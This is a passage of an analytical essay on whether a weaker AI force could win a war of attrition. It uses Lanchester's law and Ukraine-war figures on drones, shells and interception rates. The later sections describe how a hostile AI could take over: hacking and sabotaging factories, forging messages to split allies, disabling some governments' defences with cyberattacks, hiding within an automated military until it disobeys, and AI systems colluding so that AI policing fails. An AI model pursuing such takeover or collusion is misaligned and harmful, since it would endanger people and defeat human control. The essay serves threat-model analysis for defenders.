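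#### Adding the factories

The model has no production in it. If both sides also build weapons while they fight, and the weapons are equally good, the side that starts behind wins if

extra weapons built per month > shortfall × enemy weapons each weapon destroys per month

If the AI and its opponent produced weapons at the same rate, the gap between them would widen by a fixed proportion each month. To close it, the AI has to outproduce its opponent by more weapons each month than the gap would otherwise grow.

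Suppose the AI starts with 500 weapons and its opponent with 600, and each weapon destroys one enemy weapon every ten months. The AI then has to outproduce its opponent by more than 10 weapons a month. If each weapon instead destroys two a month, the AI has to outproduce its opponent by more than 200 a month. Production therefore matters less when the fighting is fast.

Starting production late also hurts the AI. In the slower war, with no production on either side, its 500 weapons would last about 12 months. If its new line started after six months, the gap would have grown from 100 to about 182 weapons, and the AI would need more than 18 extra weapons a month. A line that took a year to ramp up would be too late.

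#### When the law fails

Lanchester assumed that every weapon on each side has the enemy in view and within range, and that it switches to a new target as soon as it destroys the last. A surprise attack breaks this assumption because one side shoots first. If the AI destroyed 120 of the 600 weapons before the opponent could reply, its 500 would win with 140 left. The first strike in this example has to destroy just over a sixth of the enemy's weapons to make up for a yield of 50 per cent.

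The law also doesn't fit weapons of mass destruction, because one warhead can destroy many targets at once. The arithmetic of a disarming strike fits these weapons better, and in a disarming strike reliability matters more than the number of weapons.

Dispersal weakens the advantage of numbers. When gunners fire into an area without seeing their targets, they hit less often as the targets thin out, so a force's strength depends on its numbers rather than the square of its numbers. The 600 would still beat the 500, but with only 100 left. A force that spreads over twice the area halves the damage it takes, which would be enough for the 500 to win. MacKay describes a small, far more effective force surrounded by targets, which can win at least the early stages of a battle that the square law predicts it would lose.

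The law fits real battles poorly. MacKay reports that attempts to fit such models to battles like Kursk and the Ardennes gave such a wide range of best-fitting values that the models are little use for predicting a particular battle. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the poor results to chance events in combat. The law can still show how much harm a bad yield could do, but the figure of 332 survivors is not a forecast.

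### Drones over Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine is the best recent test of whether large numbers of cheap weapons can make up for lower quality. Most of the figures come from the Ukrainian government and its intelligence services, which have a stake in how the war is perceived, and outsiders can check few of these figures.

Ukraine's most numerous weapon is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using its camera. *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026) relays a January statement by the country's National Security and Defence Council that FPVs appeared at the front in 2023 because Ukraine was short of artillery shells, and that three years later more than 160 companies could make over 8 million a year. Actual output is less certain. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026),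 a serviceman puts the plan for 2026 at 8 to 9 million. The headline of Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is misleading, because the ministry announced that deliveries had risen to almost 3.7 times their earlier level and gave no production figure.

The ministry counts hits, which units confirm on video in return for points they can spend on equipment. It recorded 819,737 in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reports that the monthly count rose from 105,800 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. These counts don't show how many drones missed. If factories were making 8 million FPVs a year, there were about three hits in June for every ten FPVs built that month. The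 real share of FPVs that hit could be well above or below that, because the true output could be lower and some hits come from other kinds of drone, including reusable bombers.

FPV drones partly substituted for scarce shells. They are a different product that small firms can make and a pilot can aim, rather than a crude shell. Military Times cites the retired Australian general Mick Ryan, who found that drones had complemented artillery, tanks and infantry without replacing them.

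Russia's long-range drones are a better test of crude quantity. The main type, the Geran, is a Russian version of the Iranian Shahed, a drone that explodes on its target. Air defences in effect reduce the yield a second time, since the attacker pays for every drone but only some arrive.

| Weapons | Share stopped | Launches for every 100 that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Russian air attacks, December 2025 | 80.2 per cent | About 500 |
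| Russian air attacks, March 2026 | 90 per cent | 1,000 |
| Russian Geran-4 jet drones, three months to October 2026 | Nearly 60 per cent | About 250 |
| Ukrainian drones and missiles over Russia, summer 2026 | More than 90 per cent | More than 1,000 |

The first two rates come from Kossov's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026). UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* reports the third, which comes from the Ukrainian General Staff. The last is an analysts' estimate that Racurs' *Меньше 10% украинских БпЛА могут пробить российскую оборону, пишет AP* (2026) relays from the Associated Press.

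Trud's *Мащабно производство* gives the cost of a Shahed-type drone as $20,000 to $70,000. At March's interception rate, each drone that got through would have cost Russia $200,000 to $700,000. Russia accepted that cost and ordered more than 100,000 drones for 2026, which Ukrainian intelligence calls a systematic bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*).

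But Russia improved its results in the summer mainly by changing the drone. UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026) gives Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia made about 5,500 drones a month in March and 5,800 in August, of which about 3,000 had jet engines. Output hardly rose, yet a Geran-4 was about four times as likely to get through as the average weapon had been in March. Without the new design, Russia would have needed to launch four times as many drones for the same effect.

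UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports that Russia took about two and a half years to get from its first jet drone experiments to large-scale production. Russia began making one model, the Geran-3, then dropped it because Ukrainian interceptors could catch it. It test-launched the Geran-4 in late 2025, and by the following August was making Geran-4s and the related Geran-5s by the thousand, with small turbojets imported from China as civilian goods. Existing factories and an imported engine shortened the Geran-4's ramp to less than a year, but Russia had first needed to build the Geran-3 and see it fail.

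Sheer quantity has worked better against large, fixed targets. *AI and Cheap Weapons* reports that drones with a survival rate of just 20 per cent knocked out a third of Ukraine's electrical grid in a week. Russia also deliberately builds decoys, which serve the same purpose as the 500 duds in the example. Sutea, in *Shahed is evolving threat that will keep haunting Ukraine*, describes foam and plywood drones that cost about $10,000, imitate the Geran and make up roughly 40 per cent of Russian launches. Some now carry small warheads, so Ukraine can't safely ignore them.

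Ukraine has also needed quantity. It launched three times as many long-range strikes in July 2026 as in January, according to Racurs, even though few got through. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reports that the success rate of the FP-1, one of Ukraine's main strike drones, had fallen steeply before showing signs of recovery in June. A drone that works perfectly when it leaves the factory can become much less useful within months as the enemy adapts.

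### Shells and interceptors

Artillery ammunition is a clearer example of poor quality in large quantities. *Brothers in Arms*, a report from the London defence institute RUSI, estimates that Russia fired an average of 22,729 rounds a day over the period it studied. Without 5.8 million North Korean rounds, the average would have been 13,493.

In 2024 a senior Ukrainian intelligence officer said that about half of the North Korean shells were duds, according to Radio Free Asia's *Ukraine military official*. Asia Business Daily's *Many Found Defective Upon Dismantling"…Russia Struggles with 'Defective North Korean Shells'* reports that someone on the Russian side took five of the shells apart, and that many lacked a wire that helps keep the gun barrel clean. Even if half the North Korean shells failed, the rest would have added about 4,600 working shells a day, letting Russia fire a third more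 than it otherwise could have. RUSI judges that many of the offensives of 2024 would have been much more difficult and costly without them.

So quantity did replace quality here, but it also caused harm that extra shells can't undo. Kyiv Independent's *General Staff* relays a Ukrainian claim that defective shells damaged Russian guns and mortars and injured soldiers.

Russia got the shells quickly because many came from a stockpile rather than new production, but the stockpile ran down. By November 2025 North Korea had more than halved its deliveries and was sending outdated shells, according to the same intelligence officer (Hlushchenko, 2025, *North Korea has reduced shell supplies to Russia*). In July 2026 it still provided up to 40 per cent of Russia's artillery ammunition (Zakharchenko, 2026, *North Korea Now Provides Up to 40% of Russia's Artillery Ammunition*). An AI that seized a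 large stock of ammunition could also tolerate many duds at first, but it would need a factory before the stock ran out.

Western governments have been slow to expand production, even of shells designed decades ago. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million rounds within a year, but it had delivered only about half by the deadline. The US Army's output of 155-millimetre shells was roughly 14,000 a month before the 2022 invasion. It aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025 but was still making about 40,000 that summer. Money and a proven product were therefore not enough to raise output quickly. However, neither the EU nor the United States put its economy on a war footing, which an AI or a frightened opponent might do.

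Air-defence missiles are harder to replace with something crude, because an interceptor that misses lets the attacker through. According to Trud, President Zelensky said in January 2026 that several of Ukraine's air-defence systems had recently had no missiles. In October the military still named a missile shortage as one of the limits on its defences.

Ukraine's partial answer was another cheap drone, the interceptor. Sutea reports that Ukraine made 100,000 of them in 2025, and that they accounted for 70 per cent of the Shaheds destroyed in January 2026. They went from combat trials to use at scale in about a year. But most of them were too slow to catch the jet drones that Russia sent next. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July, and that the share of drones Ukraine shot down fell. Ukraine now has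 to refine a faster interceptor and scale up production again.

### Ways to avoid a war of factories

An AI could avoid this kind of war, or tilt it in its favour, in several ways, such as sabotaging the other side's production. In the model with factories, stopping the enemy from finishing a weapon is worth exactly as much as finishing one. Sutea argues that Russia could develop successive versions of the Geran because its factories, the main one 1,300 kilometres from Ukraine, faced no serious and sustained threat. An AI might sabotage such a factory by hacking its computers, or target a supplier that many factories share, such as the maker of a small jet engine.

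An AI might also turn suppliers against their customers. In November 2026, Ukrainian intelligence claimed that North Korea had temporarily halted some arms deliveries to Russia over a dispute (Bremer, 2026, *Kyiv claims North Korea temporarily halted arms shipments to Russia over dispute*). An AI that was good at forging messages could try to start such disputes. But it would be hard to stop an industry spread over 160 companies this way, and a month's delay would help only if the AI could make use of that time.

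Better aim is another way. In his interview with Patel, Shulman gave the example of the 100-to-1 losses in the Iraq wars. If two forces were equal in number and one destroyed 100 enemy weapons for each one it lost, its weapons would be 100 times as effective. Under the square law, it could then win with just over a tenth of the enemy's numbers. With such a large advantage, yields of 50 or 70 per cent would make little difference.

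The Americans had other advantages besides aim, and Iraq had no comparable weapons to adapt with. In Ukraine both sides adapt within months. AI might still help there. *AI and Cheap Weapons* points out that a drone that steers itself would not depend on the satellite signals and radio links that defenders jam. Ukraine's monthly hits nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, but its defence ministry signed drone contracts worth twice as much as a year earlier, so the extra hits may come from more drones rather than better aim.

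Dividing the opponents would help a weak force even if its weapons were no better. Suppose the AI's 500 weapons fought the opponents' 600 in two separate groups of 300. The AI would have 400 left after the first battle and about 265 after the second. A yield of 50 per cent would then be enough to win, though it would be too low for a single battle against all 600. Shulman expects an AI to use the distrust between governments in a similar way, by strengthening some as allies and disabling the defences of others with cyberattacks. This works only if the second group stays out while the AI destroys the first, and governments that saw an AI attack one country would have good reason to combine.

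The last way is for the AI to avoid open war until its opponents have no comparable force left to fight with. In Shulman's slower scenario, people have already built a largely automated military when it disobeys an order. The factories would have produced that military before the AI revealed itself.

### Defenders with AI and factories of their own

Sceptics can reply that each of these plans replaces a difficult manufacturing problem with another difficult task. The sabotage has to work at enough sites, the weapons have to stay accurate despite the enemy's countermeasures, the opponents have to stay divided, and the hidden control has to go undetected.

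How much this counts against the AI depends on whether it needs one of these plans to work or all of them. If each of the four had an independent 30 per cent chance of working, at least one would succeed 76 per cent of the time, but all four would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Shulman thinks of the AI's options as a portfolio, which suggests that it could do without some of them. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. Engineers who found sabotage in a factory would start checking the army's software too, so one failure could expose the rest.

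The defenders would also have AI. If both sides use it to improve their aim by the same amount, the gains cancel and the larger force regains its advantage. If the defenders have three times as many weapons, the AI's weapons each have to be more than nine times as effective, and stay that way while the defenders use their own systems to look for countermeasures.

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, expects that once intelligence is plentiful, the scarce resources will be laboratories, production lines, test ranges and reports from the battlefield. He gives the example of the American P-51 fighter of the Second World War, which had poor range and performed badly at altitude until pilots complained and engineers gave it a different engine. Lavelle is writing about competition between countries, but human governments and companies own nearly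 all of those resources, so by his argument the defenders would have the advantage at the start of a war against an AI. He also recommends cheap, short-lived weapons and plants that can switch designs quickly, both of which governments could build in advance.

All this assumes that the defenders' AI works for them. In Shulman's slower scenario it doesn't, because hostile systems have already taken over the computers on every side. He points out that having one AI police the others fails if all of them want a takeover and act together. A human army that couldn't trust its own software would have to fight with what it could operate by hand, and it might not control its factories either.
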